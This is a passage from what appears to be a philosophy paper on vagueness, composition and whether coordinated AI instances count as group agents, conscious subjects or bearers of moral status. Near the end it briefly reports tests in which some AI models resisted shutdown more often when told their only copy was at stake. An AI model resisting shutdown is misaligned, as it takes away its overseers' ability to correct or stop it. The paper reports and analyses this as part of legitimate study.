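∃x₁ … ∃x₁₀₂₃ (x₁ ≠ x₂ ∧ … ∧ x₁₀₂₂ ≠ x₁₀₂₃ ∧ ∀y (y = x₁ ∨ … ∨ y = x₁₀₂₃))

The contrast matters because Sider assumes, without much defence, that a vague sentence must contain a vague word. Castillo-Gamboa defends this principle in *The Argument from Determinate Vagueness*. We make a sentence precise by making its words precise, so a precisification of "some cat is big" consists of precisifications of "some", "cat" and "big". If the sentence is vague, it has a true precisification and a false one, and these must differ over at least one word. So if every word but one in a vague sentence is precise, the remaining word must be vague.

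In case 55, "there are exactly eleven agents" is true if we set the threshold at 50 and false if we set it at 60. The two precisifications differ only in what they put in place of A, so A is the source of the vagueness. If composition is restricted, it might be vague how many objects there are, as with Korman's half-assembled hammer. By the same reasoning, the vagueness would then come from the quantifiers, since a sentence stating how many objects there are contains nothing else that looks vague.

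### Three verdicts on case 55

Supervaluationists will say that "the fusion of the ten is an agent" is neither true nor false in case 55, because it is true on sixteen precisifications and false on fifteen. The proportion makes no difference, so the verdict is the same in case 41, where the fusion meets only two of the thresholds. "Something here is a group agent" is also neither true nor false, since only the fusion of all ten could make it true. But "there are either ten agents or eleven" is true, because every threshold yields one number or the other.

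Epistemicists hold that one threshold is correct and that nobody can find out which. If it is 52, then in case 55 the fusion is an agent, there are eleven agents, and "something here is a group agent" is true. If it is 60, there are ten agents and the sentence is false.

In *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, Magidor sets out Williamson's explanation of why nobody can know whether a vague word applies in a borderline case. People could easily have used the word slightly differently, and its meaning would then have shifted. Suppose a researcher believes that the fusion is an agent in case 55, and she is right because the threshold is 52. If other people had used "agent" a little more strictly, the threshold might have been 57. The researcher would probably still have said "the fusion is an agent", and she would have been wrong. Williamson thinks that a belief that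 could so easily have been false is not knowledge. Magidor has criticised this explanation elsewhere, but she accepts it here for the sake of argument.

Degree theorists must say how true it is that the fusion is a group agent. One simple choice is the share of permissible thresholds that the fusion meets, which is 16/31, or about 0.52. On the usual rules, "something is F" is as true as its truest instance, so "something here is a group agent" is also true to degree 0.52. So is "there are exactly eleven agents", while "there are exactly ten agents" is true to degree 0.48. An "or" sentence is only as true as its truer half, so "there are either ten agents or eleven" is also true to degree 0.52, which seems too low for something that nobody doubts.

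### How the sentence can be vague when "something" is not

On all three accounts, then, "something here is a group agent" can have a borderline case. In case 55, "something" covers the same 1,023 fusions whatever the threshold, and the sentence is vague because of its other words. Its vagueness is therefore not the vague existence that Lewis and Sider reject, even though it begins with "something".

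A principle that Carmichael (2011), in *Vague Composition Without Vague Existence*, finds behind Lewis's argument makes the difference clearer. Write ∇ for "it is vague whether". The principle is

∇∃x φ → ∃x ∇φ

In words, if it is vague whether something is φ, then there is something of which it is vague whether it is φ. Carmichael thinks that anyone who explains vagueness by precisifications has to accept this principle, unless "something" is itself vague. When φ is "a group agent", the principle implies that if it is vague whether there is a group agent, then there is something of which it is vague whether it is a group agent. In case 55 there is such a thing, namely the fusion of the ten instances.

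Suppose that composition is restricted and that it is vague whether there is anything besides the ten instances. The principle implies that there is something of which it is vague whether it is a thing besides the ten. But if it isn't one of the ten, it is hard to see what could be vague about that. Lewis asked what thing could be such that it is vague whether it exists, and he thought there was no sensible answer. A borderline agent has to exist to be borderline, and universalists hold that there is always a fusion that can be the borderline agent.

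Existence can still *seem* vague in case 55, because someone who asks "Is there anything there besides the ten instances?" may tacitly mean "any agent" by "anything", and "agent" is vague.

Some philosophers think that even the unrestricted "something" is vague. In *How To Precisify Quantifiers*, Båve tries to refute Sider's argument that it can't be. Castillo-Gamboa describes another reply, due to Jeff Russell, which compares "something" with "red". It would be a mistake to require every precisification of "red" to cover every red thing, because different precisifications cover different things, and some leave out something red. So requiring every precisification of "something" to cover everything assumes that "something" isn't vague, which is the point in dispute. Castillo-Gamboa sympathises with this reply but argues that it doesn't save restricted composition. He thinks that restricted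 composition leads to an especially strange kind of vague existence, which even believers in vague existence should reject. On this kind of vague existence, it is not definitely false that there is something that actually doesn't exist.

If Båve or Russell is right, Lewis and Sider's argument for universalism faces a serious problem. But the verdicts on case 55 stay the same for anyone who accepts universalism for another reason, because "agent" is vague whether or not "something" is.

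### Whether epistemicists have a reason to be universalists

An epistemicist who accepts hidden boundaries for "agent" and "bald" could apparently accept one for "compose" too, and so reject the premise that composition has no sharp cut-offs.

Magidor thinks this response confuses two meanings of "sharp cut-off". Sider means a pair of neighbouring cases where composition *definitely* occurs in one and *definitely* does not occur in the other. Epistemicists don't accept such cut-offs even for "bald". If the hidden threshold for agency is 52, the fusion is an agent in case 52 and not in case 51, but neither fact is definite. The last definite non-agent is in case 39 and the first definite agent is in case 70. So an epistemicist can agree with Sider that composition has no sharp cut-offs in his sense.

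Magidor finds a less obvious way for epistemicists to resist Sider's argument. To show that composition is never borderline, Sider needs to get from "it is borderline whether these two atoms compose something" to "it is borderline whether there are at least three objects". For this step Magidor supplies a principle she calls *Distribution*: if *p* is definite, and "if *p* then *q*" is definite, then *q* is definite. If the atoms definitely compose something just when there are at least three objects, Distribution ensures that if one of these claims is borderline, so is the other. Supervaluationists, degree theorists and Williamson all accept the principle, but Magidor argues that epistemicists of Williamson's kind should not.

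Her main example uses the hidden boundary of "tall". Let *n* be that height in metres. She argues that the first two of these claims are definite but that the third is not:

- "Tall" refers to being over *n* metres in height.
- If "tall" refers to being over *n* metres in height, then someone is tall just in case they are over *n* metres.
- Someone is tall just in case they are over *n* metres.

The conditional is definite because we can know it just by thinking about what "refers" means. It is more surprising that the first claim is definite, because nobody can know that it is true. But not all ignorance is due to vagueness, since many exact truths in mathematics are also unknown. On Magidor's account, roughly, a sentence is borderline only if people could easily have used it to mean something false while the facts that actually make it true stayed the same. If we hold fixed the fact that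 "tall" refers to being over *n* metres, nobody could have meant anything else by "tall", so the first claim is definite. Williamson disagrees and says that such claims are borderline.

Magidor also describes a case about composition itself. Two atoms are a mile apart, and nothing else exists. Speakers are torn between two uses of "compose". On one, atoms compose something only if they are less than a millimetre apart. On the other, saying that some atoms compose means only that those atoms exist, which adds nothing to the number of objects. Actual usage slightly favours the stricter meaning but could easily have favoured the looser one. Magidor concludes that it is borderline whether the atoms compose, but definite that there are fewer than three objects. She says her models don't prove that Sider's step fails, but she thinks they leave him with the burden of showing that it holds.

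So whether epistemicists can still use the vagueness argument depends on Distribution. If Williamson is right to accept it, they have the same reason as anyone else to be universalists. If Magidor is right, the case for denying borderline composition has a gap, and they need some other reason to believe that the ten unrelated instances have a fusion.

The count of agents doesn't depend on Distribution. People could easily have used the word "agent" in a way that made "There are exactly eleven agents" false, even with the ten instances and their plan unchanged. The sentence is therefore borderline in case 55 by Magidor's own standard, whereas a sentence that only counts objects contains no word whose meaning could shift like that.

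An epistemicist who gives up universalism for AI instances might end up with two hidden boundaries in the series. Perhaps the ten instances first compose an object in case 47, and that object is first an agent in case 52. The argument for asking only about agency would then fail, because existence would depend on coordination. But someone who learned that the object exists in case 50 would still have to ask whether it is an agent.

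### A vague name

Perhaps the vagueness is in the name we use for the collective. Suppose that an eleventh instance reads the other ten's logs once a day and occasionally corrects the plan. The company calls its system "the swarm", but there may be no answer to whether the swarm includes the eleventh instance. There is a fusion of ten instances and a fusion of eleven, and nobody has decided which one the name refers to, just as nobody has decided the exact borders of the outback in Lewis's example.

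Smith (2007), in *Vague Singulars, Semantic Indecision, and the Metaphysics of Persons*, distinguishes two claims that help here. Let *s* stand for "the swarm":

- definitely ∃x (*s* = x)
- ∃x definitely (*s* = x)

The upper claim is true because whichever fusion the name refers to, that fusion exists. If vagueness is semantic indecision, the lower claim is false because no fusion is definitely the one the name refers to. So the swarm definitely exists, even though it is vague which object it is. Universalism supports this explanation by guaranteeing that both candidate fusions exist.

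A vague name can't explain the vagueness in case 55. If we replace it with "the fusion of these ten instances" (assuming, with Tarski, that there is only one), we know exactly which object we are discussing, but it is still vague whether that object is an agent. In practice, "the swarm is an agent" may be vague because both "the swarm" and "agent" are vague. The company can make "the swarm" precise by publishing a list of members, but it would have to clarify "agent" separately.

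Smith draws a more troubling consequence from vague names. He imagines that "I" has several equally good candidate referents, each a slightly different collection of particles. If only one of them were conscious and acted, it would be a better candidate than the others, so all of them must be conscious agents. Smith finds this wildly implausible. He argues that anyone who accepts either semantic indecision or the best-developed versions of epistemicism has to conclude that people are not composite material objects. He says the only established view that avoids this conclusion locates vagueness in objects themselves, so that a person could be one object with no settled number of particles. He doesn't say whether we should accept the argument or reject one of its premises.

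His reasoning suggests that if the swarm is an agent and both fusions are equally good candidates for the name "the swarm", both are agents. Our series avoided this by allowing only one candidate. A real system could have many, which makes its agents harder to count but gives no reason to reopen the question of whether the collective exists. If vagueness is in objects instead, the swarm might be a single object that neither definitely has nor definitely lacks the eleventh instance as a part. We would still have to ask whether that object is an agent.

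### Vague parts without vague existence

Carmichael believes in restricted composition but also thinks that existence is never vague. He reconciles these beliefs by making "compose" and "part" vague instead.

He imagines some particles that are not quite unified enough to definitely compose a cloud. On his view, there is definitely a further object, which he calls a *proto-cloud*, but it is vague whether the particles are parts of it. If they draw closer together, the proto-cloud becomes a cloud, as a proto-star becomes a star, and nothing new comes into existence. The proto-cloud is located where all or some of the particles are, even though no particle is definitely a part of it. So it may be vague whether the particles compose something without being vague how many objects there are. *Why the Vagueness Argument is Unsound* (2010) also rejects the step from vague composition to a vague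 number of objects.

Carmichael needs a sharp line for when the proto-cloud begins to exist, and he gets one by repeating the word "definitely". A case of non-composition is *super-definite* if the particles definitely don't compose anything, definitely definitely don't, and so on without end. In such a case, nothing exists that the particles compose or nearly compose. In every other case, something does. He proves that super-definite cases are themselves definitely super-definite, so there is no vagueness about where they stop. He thinks that anyone who explains vagueness by precisifications already has to accept such a line. He also thinks nobody has a clear intuition against it, just as few people have a view about where "definitely definitely definitely definitely red" stops applying.

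Suppose whether AI instances compose something depends on how much they coordinate. In case 0 there would be no object besides the ten instances. At some exact but unknowable point, perhaps case 12, a proto-team would appear. In case 55 the proto-team would definitely exist, but it might be vague whether the instances were parts of it.

This undercuts the argument for moving from existence to agency, because the ten unrelated instances have no fusion. But learning that a proto-team exists would tell us only that the instances are not a super-definite case of non-composition. A proto-team in case 12 is clearly not an agent on any permissible threshold, because 88 of the hundred decisions ignore the plan.

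An opponent might say that the interesting relation is the one between the particles and the proto-cloud, and that this relation is sharp. Carmichael discusses this objection and calls the relation "shmomposition". He replies that we can define shmomposition in terms of composition and "definitely", so composition is more basic. Whichever relation is more basic, we could not tell from a sharp line at case 12 whether the team in case 55 is an agent.

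### Exact answers that satisfy vague criteria

Nolan (2004), in *Vagueness, Multiplicity and Parts*, believes in universalism but thinks Lewis and Sider's argument for it fails. He is willing to grant that composition is never vague. Lewis inferred from this that composition can't follow our intuitions, which are vague. Nolan replies that an exact answer can satisfy a vague criterion. He imagines a dictator who must exempt one bald citizen from tax each year. "Bald" is vague, but if the dictator picks a man without a single hair, the choice is exact and definitely meets the condition.

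Intuitions about AI instances might work in the same way. It may seem obvious that instances that do everything by a joint plan compose something, and that instances that have nothing to do with each other don't. A cut-off at case 30, 55 or 80 would fit both intuitions. So the fact that coordination comes in degrees doesn't show that composition is independent of it. If there were such a cut-off, whether a collective exists would have an exact answer that depended on coordination, and the team would compose something while the random assortment would not.

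Sider objects that an exact cut-off would be arbitrary. Nolan doubts that this adds much. Believers in restricted composition needn't claim to know where the cut-off is, and although they may have no explanation for it, universalists don't explain their principle either. Nolan agrees that universalism's greater simplicity counts in its favour, but this is an argument from simplicity, not from vagueness. A universalist persuaded by Nolan can still say that the unrelated ten have a fusion and that we should ask which fusions are agents. But the case for this has to rest on the simplicity and scope of universalism, which may not convince somebody with strong intuitions about the unrelated ten.

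Nolan also points out that exact answers can't satisfy every vague criterion. One such criterion says that instances compose something if and only if they work as a team. In case 55 it is vague whether the ten work as a team. If composition is never vague, it is settled whether they compose something, so the criterion can't be definitely true. Believers in restricted composition who think that composition is exact have to weaken the criterion. A universalist can keep its full strength by applying it to agency instead, and say that the fusion of some instances is a group agent if and only if they work as a team. It can then be vague whether the fusion is a group agent in the same cases where it is vague whether the instances work as a team.

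## Whether vagueness in "agent" is harmless

A universalist gains by moving vagueness from "exists" to "agent" only if the vagueness does less damage there. It may do less, because "agent" seems to be vague in the way "bald" and "heap" are. When a man is borderline bald, there are still exact answers to how many hairs he has, how long they are and where they grow, and the only open question is whether to call him "bald".

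According to Sider, we deal with such cases by switching to more precise language, in which we can state the facts that matter and list the different things the vague word might mean. This language need not be perfectly precise. "Hair" is a little vague too, but that rarely affects whether a man is bald, and in principle we could describe his head in terms of physics.

We can treat case 55 in the series of ten instances in the same way. Fifty-five of the day's hundred decisions pass through the joint plan and 45 don't. If "decision" or "plan" were also too vague, we could describe the messages instead. Someone who has the full description and then hears that the threshold for "agent" is 50 learns how English speakers use the word, but nothing new about the instances.

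Vagueness in a word is harmless if we can state every relevant fact without the word and no permissible way of making it precise is better than the others. Whether "agent" meets these conditions depends on what it means. A *behavioural* agent is anything whose behaviour we can predict by treating it as pursuing a goal, which is roughly the definition that Jørgensen and colleagues use. A *functional* agent has representations, goals and the capacity to act on them, as List and Pettit require. A *conscious* agent is a functional agent that also has experiences. A *responsible* agent can have duties and be held accountable for what it does.

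### Whether consciousness can be borderline

Some philosophers think that nothing is really an agent unless it is conscious. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026) describes Manuel Velasquez's version of this view. Velasquez held that people literally have intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas a company has them only in an "as-if" sense. If he is right, and consciousness is never borderline, then the fusion in case 55 either has experiences or doesn't, and the description of the case may leave out this most important fact. Deciding how to use the word "agent" couldn't settle whether the fusion has experiences.

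Here, something is "conscious" if there is something it is like to be it. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares asking whether someone is conscious to asking whether a light is on. He accepts that experience can be faint, but a dim light is still on. He also accepts that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle, because either way there is an experience.

Michael Antony defends a similar view in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* by asking what it takes to conceive of a borderline case. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) illustrates the argument with baldness. Anyone who understands "bald" can imagine a row of men with less and less hair. To imagine such a row for "conscious", we need a property that varies along it. That property can't be having a point of view, because anything that has one is already conscious. It can't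 be brain complexity either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness doesn't tell us whether consciousness depends on the brain.

Simon doubts that this works, because someone might think that the concept of a conscious being includes some functional complexity, which could vary along the row. His own argument starts from the claim that every borderline case has a description that could show any competent speaker why it is borderline. An income of about $200,000 a year is such a description for "rich" in some contexts. Simon argues that there could be no such description for "conscious" if *zombies*, creatures physically just like people but without experiences, are conceivable. For any physical description of a supposed borderline case, we can conceive of something that fits it and definitely has no experiences. Describing somebody as half asleep doesn't help, because experience could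 still begin at a sharp moment.

Michael Tye thinks that if physical states give rise to consciousness, it ought to be vague, because those states have borderline cases. But he cannot conceive of a borderline case of consciousness. He concludes that all matter has a basic feature, *consciousness\**, which is never borderline, and that people are conscious because their parts also form representations "poised" to guide action. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that, as Tye admits, it can be vague whether a representation is poised, so it would be arbitrary which borderline arrangements were conscious. Schwitzgebel instead takes Tye to accept that it can be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. The theory doesn't provide a sharp, non-arbitrary boundary on either reading.

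Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness has borderline cases. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line between what is conscious and what isn't, and he argues mainly against the sharp line. On most scientific theories, consciousness depends on something that comes in degrees. Global workspace theories, for example, hold that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to systems such as memory and speech, but don't specify exactly how widely.

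If consciousness began suddenly, we might expect memory, attention and behaviour to change suddenly too, just as many properties of water change when it freezes. The evidence suggests that they don't always. If consciousness can begin suddenly without such changes, it seems to make little difference to what anybody does. Perhaps it begins as a speck of experience too small to have noticeable effects, but then it is hard to say which animal has only a speck. Lizards have complex vision, so a lizard that saw anything would presumably see more than a grey dot.

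Schwitzgebel agrees that we cannot imagine what a borderline state is like, but he thinks this is the wrong test. Imagining what a state is like means imagining that it is definitely like something, which makes it a clear case. We also don't need to fully understand a concept to use it. People in 1500 might have thought that gold shades gradually into lead and that life has a sharp boundary, when the truth was closer to the reverse.

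Borderline consciousness would seem inconceivable even if it existed, so its seeming inconceivable is weak evidence against it. The case for it, however, depends on a broadly scientific view of consciousness. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, common versions of the leading theories of consciousness are false. Schwitzgebel keeps such theories and denies that consciousness is sharp. Someone who is surer that consciousness is sharp than that any such theory is true can instead reject the theories.

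AI may provide unusually clear examples of borderline consciousness if global workspace theories are right. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* points out that an AI system can make information available to only some of its later processes. For example, a report in a team of ten instances might reach six of them.

David Papineau thinks that "conscious" is indeterminate in a different way. If people had a word for whale oil and somebody introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same, their past use of the word might not settle whether it applied to the substitute. Similarly, "conscious" might refer to a functional state or to the brain state that always accompanies it in people. If an AI team could have the functional state but not the brain state, even perfect coordination would leave it a borderline case. Schwitzgebel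 finds this sort of indeterminacy less clear than the sort that comes from differences of degree.

### Counting conscious subjects

Lewis and Sider argued that composition cannot be vague because the number of objects cannot be vague. Someone who thinks the number of conscious subjects cannot be vague can make a parallel argument. Suppose none of the ten instances has experiences by itself, and somebody connects them gradually.

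1. If connecting the instances can turn a fusion that isn't a subject into one that is, there can be a series of very similar cases from no subjects to one.
2. Every such series contains either a case where it is vague how many subjects there are or a sharp cut-off.
3. It cannot be vague how many subjects there are.
4. There cannot be a sharp cut-off.
5. So connecting the instances cannot turn a fusion that isn't a subject into one that is.

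Without premise 4, the remaining premises imply that either there is a sharp cut-off or there cannot be a series from no subjects to one subject.

Premise 3 needs a different defence from the one that Lewis and Sider gave. With S for "is a conscious subject", "there is exactly one subject" is

∃x (Sx ∧ ∀y (Sy → y = x))

This sentence contains S, so it could be vague even if "there is" isn't. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to show that S has no borderline cases, as Antony and Simon try to do.

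Goff sees the appeal of premise 4. He argues that some *property dualists*, who think consciousness is something over and above the physical, are committed to a cut-off so exact that slightly adjusting one particle could make an object conscious. He finds this deeply implausible and concludes that they must count every macroscopic object as conscious. If universalism is true, these objects seem to include the one composed of the machines running the ten unrelated instances.

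Luke Roelofs goes further and holds that every fusion of concrete things is a conscious subject. By Schwitzgebel's estimate, each particle in your body would then belong to something like 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Roelofs reserves the term "intelligent subject" for roughly the things we ordinarily think of as conscious, and accepts that this term is vague. So even if every fusion is conscious, the boundary around the subjects most people care about is still vague.

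Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, reject premise 3. They use "subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that somebody has together, such as tasting a cake while remembering a town. They imagine a conscious AI made up of a system in orbit and 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. There is plausibly one subject if the connections between them are dense enough, and there may be 201 if the connections are sparse. In between, there may be no definite number, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson warn that giving the number as 101 would make the system sound too much like 101 people.

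They also describe two alien brains that slowly merge. At first each has a million experiences of its own, and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor. By the end they share a million experiences, and each has only one of its own, a green dot for one brain and a red dot for the other. There seem to be two subjects at the beginning and one at the end, with no obvious moment when the number changes.

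A related case could arise when AI instances exchange messages. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a mind spread over several bodies, a borderline case between one mind and a group of individuals. Some of what happens inside it may be neither definitely introspection nor definitely communication.

We can reject premise 3 for functional agents, whatever we think about conscious subjects. A competent speaker who is told that fifty-five of the hundred decisions pass through the plan can see why the fusion in case 55 is a borderline agent, so this description meets Simon's requirement. It doesn't matter what, if anything, it is like to be the fusion.

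If an agent must be both functionally organised and conscious, a sharp boundary for consciousness might not remove the vagueness. Suppose the fusion becomes conscious at exactly case 60, and the permissible functional thresholds still run from 40 to 70. In cases 60 to 69, the fusion is conscious but meets only some of the permissible thresholds, so these cases are still borderline, while cases 40 to 59 no longer are. If consciousness began at case 80, there would be no borderline cases.

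### Speakers who are themselves agents

If vagueness is semantic indecision, speakers could settle whether the fusion in case 55 is an agent by deciding how to use "agent". But deciding is something agents do, so it may seem circular for agency to depend on a decision.

The circle disappears once we separate the word "agent" from what it describes. Speakers can change which things the word applies to, but not what those things do. If they narrowed it to exclude people, people would still make decisions. Speakers also don't have to agree on an exact threshold before anyone counts as an agent, because ordinary adults are agents on every permissible threshold, and there are enough of them to give the word a use. It may be unsettled whether a borderline collective's use of the word counts too. That might make it vague which thresholds are permissible, but this was probably vague already.

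Smith finds that if people are material objects, "I" has many candidate referents, which raises a harder problem. He claims that he can't falsely believe that he exists, and infers that there must be something "I" definitely refers to. Anyone who accepts the many candidates has to say "I exist, but nothing is definitely what I refer to by 'I'", which is hard to say sincerely.

A materialist could reply that "I" is precise even though other words for material objects are vague. Smith answers that "human body" would then have to be precise too, because each thing it might apply to would be something "I" might refer to. Epistemicism doesn't avoid the problem either. On the versions Smith discusses, "I" has one referent, but nobody can tell which candidate it is. Smith finds it just as hard to believe that it is unclear what he refers to by "I".

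Smith's further claim that all the candidates would be conscious agents is open to question. Simon writes in a footnote that the name "David Chalmers" could have many candidate referents, all conscious, without there being many conscious beings, just as there are not many David Chalmerses. For example, the candidates might share a single state that is enough for consciousness.

Smith's argument is about which object the speaker is, not whether the speaker is an agent. If every candidate for "I" is an agent, "I am an agent" is true however we make "I" precise, so nobody has to decide whether the speaker is an agent.

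Whether the speaker is an agent would be unsettled only if the speaker were a borderline case. Suppose the ten instances in case 55 jointly produce the sentence "I am an agent." Whether anyone has asserted this may be as vague as whether the fusion of the instances is an agent. This vagueness is harmless if "agent" is used in its functional sense. But if the question is whether the fusion has experiences, and Simon is right, there is a definite answer, and a decision about how to use the word "agent" can only obscure it.

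Fourie describes *enactivist* accounts, on which an agent must set its own boundary rather than have an observer define it. A swarm that chose and replaced its own members might come closer to this than one whose members the company chose. But a swarm might choose only some of its members, so setting a boundary is also a matter of degree. Enactivists can accept that speakers decide how much of its own boundary a swarm must set to count as an "agent", while denying that speakers decide where that boundary is.

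### What we owe to borderline agents

Unlike "bald", which is also vague, "agent" is a word on which responsibility, rights and penalties often depend. It can seem wrong for the treatment of a person or a collective to depend on a word when it is unsettled whether the word applies.

A vague word is different from a vague obligation. Suppose a company's rules say that staff must ask permission before they shut down an agent. The rule leaves case 55 unsettled, but the company can settle it by writing "any group that makes at least half its decisions by a joint plan". If the rule exists to prevent the loss of unfinished work, this may be enough, though a rule that measures the unfinished work directly might be better. If the rule exists because the group's own interests matter, the new wording cannot change whether they do, just as a country cannot make cruelty to fish acceptable by redefining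 "animal".

According to *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, some of the interests of a being with moral status count for their own sake, not only because somebody else cares about them. Some ethical theories hold that moral status requires a capacity for conscious experience, but the paper leaves open whether beings without that capacity could have moral status. If moral status requires consciousness, the dispute over borderline consciousness is also a dispute over whether moral status can be borderline. Simon raises this question about fish, developing foetuses and patients in a vegetative state, but doesn't answer it.

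The theories of vagueness suggest different ways to act if moral status can be borderline. Suppose that shutting down a team would benefit people by 40 units and harm the team by 60, but the harm matters only if the team has moral status. These numbers are invented, and real benefits and harms of this kind would be very hard to measure.

For an epistemicist, the team either has moral status or doesn't, and we don't know which. We might treat this uncertainty like any other risk. If we are 50% confident that the team has moral status, the expected harm of shutting it down is 30, and shutting it down seems better. At 70% confidence, the expected harm is 42, and leaving it on seems better. A degree theorist might do similar arithmetic for another reason. If it is true to degree 0.5 that the team has moral status, perhaps its interests have half their usual weight, even though we know everything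 about it.

On a supervaluationist view, shutting the team down is wrong on some ways of making "agent" precise and permissible on others, so "it is wrong" is neither true nor false. Estimating a probability doesn't help, because there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about. We need a further principle, such as avoiding anything that is wrong on even one way of making the term precise. This could forbid a great deal if "agent" has a wide range of acceptable meanings.

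Often a third option makes the choice easier. If the company can save the team's state and pause it, benefiting people by 35 units without harming the team, the result is at most five units worse than shutting the team down. Developers could also avoid building collectives that might have borderline moral status, though it may be hard to tell where the borderline cases begin.

Responsibility needs separate treatment, because something can have rights without being answerable for its actions. Fourie points out that newborns are legal persons but do not have an adult's legal capacity. Virginia Held argued that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible but that a random collection of individuals cannot. This distinction fits the two groups of ten well, but a procedure can control more or fewer of a group's decisions. A court can decide how much control is enough for a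 fine, but its ruling can't settle whether the group deserves blame or whether a fine will change its behaviour.

### A boundary that nobody chose

Speakers also may not be free to put the threshold anywhere between 40 and 70. Lewis thought that some properties are more *natural* than others. Having a certain electric charge makes things genuinely alike and helps explain what they do, while being either a spoon or more than a mile from Paris does neither. Sider used Lewis's theory of meaning to argue that "exists" is not vague. On that theory, if several candidate meanings fit a word's use equally well, the word has the most natural of those meanings.

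If something important changes at case 52, "agent" might refer to a property that begins there, even if nobody has noticed the change. A speaker who chose a threshold of 60 would then be changing the word's meaning instead of clarifying it. The apparent vagueness would not be harmless, because one of the answers that seem permissible would be better than the rest. Strictly, on Sider's account, "agent" would not be vague at all. We might be able to discover this boundary, unlike the hidden boundaries that epistemicists posit.

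A natural property need not have a sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel points out that "alive" picks out a real natural property even though some things are borderline alive. Sider could reply that life is not natural enough to count, or that "alive" has several good candidate meanings. Gold is a better example for Sider, since having 79 protons is much more exact. So evidence that agency is a natural property would not show that it begins at an exact point, because agency might be more like life than gold.

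Schwitzgebel also has an argument against sharp boundaries for consciousness that works for agency. Properties can be arranged in a series, each requiring slightly more coordination than the last. If nothing important changes between two neighbours, there is no reason to care which of them is agency, but if something important does change, there should be signs of it.

Researchers could look for a natural division between agents and non-agents by connecting AI instances in small steps. At each step, they could measure how well treating the group as a single agent predicts its behavior, how stable its goals are, how well it corrects mistakes and how it responds to penalties. If all of these improved suddenly at about the same point, across different models and tasks, that would be good evidence for a natural division. If they improved gradually or at different points, there would probably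 be several useful notions of agency and no reason to treat one as marking the real boundary. Even a sudden change would not establish a perfectly sharp boundary, because a closer look could reveal stages in between, as Schwitzgebel says it does with freezing water.

Such an experiment would assume that coordination can produce agency. According to Fourie, Barandiaran and Almendros conclude from enactivist conditions that current language models are not agents. If the most natural property that "agent" could refer to is a form of biological organisation, AI teams may not be agents however well they coordinate. If a functional property is just as natural, past use of "agent" may not settle which of the two it refers to, as with Papineau's word for whale oil.

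### Harmless for some agents but not others

The vagueness seems harmless when "agent" is used in the behavioural sense. We can report how much better a one-agent model predicts a group than other models do, and anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer can choose a threshold that suits the purpose. They may choose badly, but that wouldn't hide any facts about the group.

The vagueness of functional agency is probably harmless too. We can describe a borderline group well enough by recording what its members know, what they aim at and how they share information. The main doubt is whether there is a natural division among such groups. Evidence of one would give us a reason to prefer some thresholds to others, but it still would not make it vague whether a group exists.

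We don't know whether the same is true of conscious agents. If Antony and Simon are right, "conscious" is not vague, and calling a group borderline would only express ignorance about whether it is conscious. If Schwitzgebel is right, "conscious" is vague much as "green" is, but without an accepted theory of consciousness we can't list the underlying facts as we can for colour. Either way, we can't yet make the word precise by choosing a threshold for coordination, because we don't know whether consciousness depends on coordination.

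Vagueness about which groups are responsible agents is harmless when people are free to set the rule for responsibility, such as who pays for damage, but not when the question is whether a group deserves blame or has interests that matter for their own sake. In those cases, a precise definition can make the rule easier to follow and still lead people to treat the group wrongly.

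## Classifying and counting multi-agent systems

Whether "these ten instances are an agent" is true depends on which instances the speaker means, what "agent" means and how much coordination is enough. A useful classification of a multi-agent system therefore states four things:

- the assembly, meaning which instances and over what period;
- the agency predicate;
- the test for that predicate, with its threshold;
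- the purpose of the classification.

An engineer might report that the ten instances running on Monday afternoon were a functional agent because at least half of their decisions passed through a joint plan, and that she wanted to know whether the work would continue without the planner. A reader who prefers a threshold of 60% can accept her measurements and disagree only about the word "agent". If she had written only "the swarm is an agent", readers who disagreed could not tell whether they were disputing her measurements or her use of the word.

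The predicate needs the most care. Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A company is then a collective, non-human legal agent, whether or not it is also a moral one. Fourie also distinguishes legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end them by acting. A law could give a swarm legal personhood without legal agency, so that it could, for instance, hold money for its victims but not sign contracts.

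Some terms for AI collectives do not imply that the collective is an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and lists large multi-agent collectives as one of four ways it might arise. A collective could be that capable without being one agent. A national economy can do far more than any single firm, but few people would say it has goals of its own.

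### Counts that skip a number

Suppose again that the permissible thresholds for "agent" run from 40% to 70% of decisions passing through a joint plan, and that a company runs three teams that score 45%, 58% and 80%. All three teams are agents if the threshold is 45% or lower, two are if it is above 45% but no higher than 58%, and one is if it is above 58%. The company should say that it has between one and three group agents.

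However, a range can mislead by including impossible counts. Suppose two teams both score 55%. Both count as agents if the threshold is 55% or lower, and neither does if it is higher, so the number of group agents is either zero or two. Averaging the count over the 31 thresholds gives 32/31, or about 1.03, which rounds to one, a count that no threshold produces. It is safer to list the permissible counts and the thresholds that produce them.

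Uncertainty about the facts also leads to ranges. In Arbel and colleagues' home-network story, an assistant and its seventeen copies might be one agent or eighteen, depending on whether they share their goals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some AI models resisted shutdown more often when told that the computer held their only copy. They think this suggests that some models care about their copies, though the message may simply have made the shutdown sound more serious. Further tests could narrow this kind of range, but not the range for the three teams, whose scores we already know.

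### The Hugging Face break-in

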